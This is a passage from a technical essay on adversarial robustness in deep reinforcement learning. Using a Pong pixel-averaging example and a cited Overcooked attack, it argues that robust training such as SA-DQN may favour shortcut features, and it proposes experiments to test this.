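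An attacker can also search for the most harmful change to the game. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, do this in the cooking game Overcooked. Before play begins, their attacker puts onions or dishes on empty counters, or onions in an empty pot, using gradients to estimate which placement makes the agent least likely to take its usual actions. They report that this significantly lowers the reward. Their agents learn action probabilities and receive an exact grid of objects instead of pixels, so the result is weak evidence about how a DQN interprets a screen. But it shows that an agent can be sensitive to ordinary objects that any player could have put there.

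A simplified Pong screen makes it clear why a shortcut may be the more robust of two features. Suppose that the picture is black except for one object made of $m$ white pixels, and that the network finds the object's height by averaging over rows:

$$h = \frac{1}{m} \sum_i y_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is its row, counted from the middle of the picture. The attacker may change each pixel by one grey step, 1/255, and can only brighten the black ones. The strongest attack brightens every pixel in the lower or upper half of the area that the sum covers. That area is 84 pixels for the opponent's paddle, which stays in one column, and all 7,056 pixels for the ball, which can be anywhere.

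| Object | White pixels | Pixels in the sum | Largest error in height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's paddle | 6 | 84 | 0.6 rows |
| Ball | 2 | 7,056 | 145 rows |

The attack would barely affect an agent that follows the opponent's paddle, because the agent's own paddle is about six rows tall and can cover a small error in position, but this agent would lose badly to a frozen opponent. An agent that follows the ball would beat the frozen opponent, but an invisible perturbation could push its estimate of the ball's position off the 84-row screen. A real network could avoid this by learning units that ignore any pixel below a certain brightness, so that a change of one grey step would have no effect. Ordinary training does little to encourage such units, though, because the background never flickers by a grey step.

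If the two features predict the Q-learning target equally well, robust training might strengthen the shortcut. SA-DQN's penalty grows with how far a permitted perturbation can shift the action gap, and in this example the shift is more than 200 times smaller for the paddle. Blüml and colleagues tested no agents with robust training, so their scores can't show whether this happens. An experimenter could test it by playing an SA-DQN agent and an ordinary DQN against the frozen opponent. If the penalty favours the paddle, the SA-DQN agent should do at least as badly as the ordinary one, however well it withstands attacks.

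Training against a frozen opponent should have the opposite weakness. It breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball, which pushes $w$ towards 1, but it does not make the agent's reading of the ball less steep. PPO's score of 18.1 on that version is evidence that the agent found the ball, but it does not measure how easily an attacker could hide it.

An experimenter could measure $w$ directly by editing the console's memory. They would set the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle independently, record the gap between the Q-values of "up" and "down" for each combination, and fit the formula for $G$ to the results. This avoids relying on the score, which collapses almost as completely at $w = 0.5$ as at $w = 0$. Repeating the measurement with an invisible perturbation added to every frame would show whether the perturbation weakens the network's response to the ball,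 shifts the gap by the same amount at every ball height, or does something less regular.
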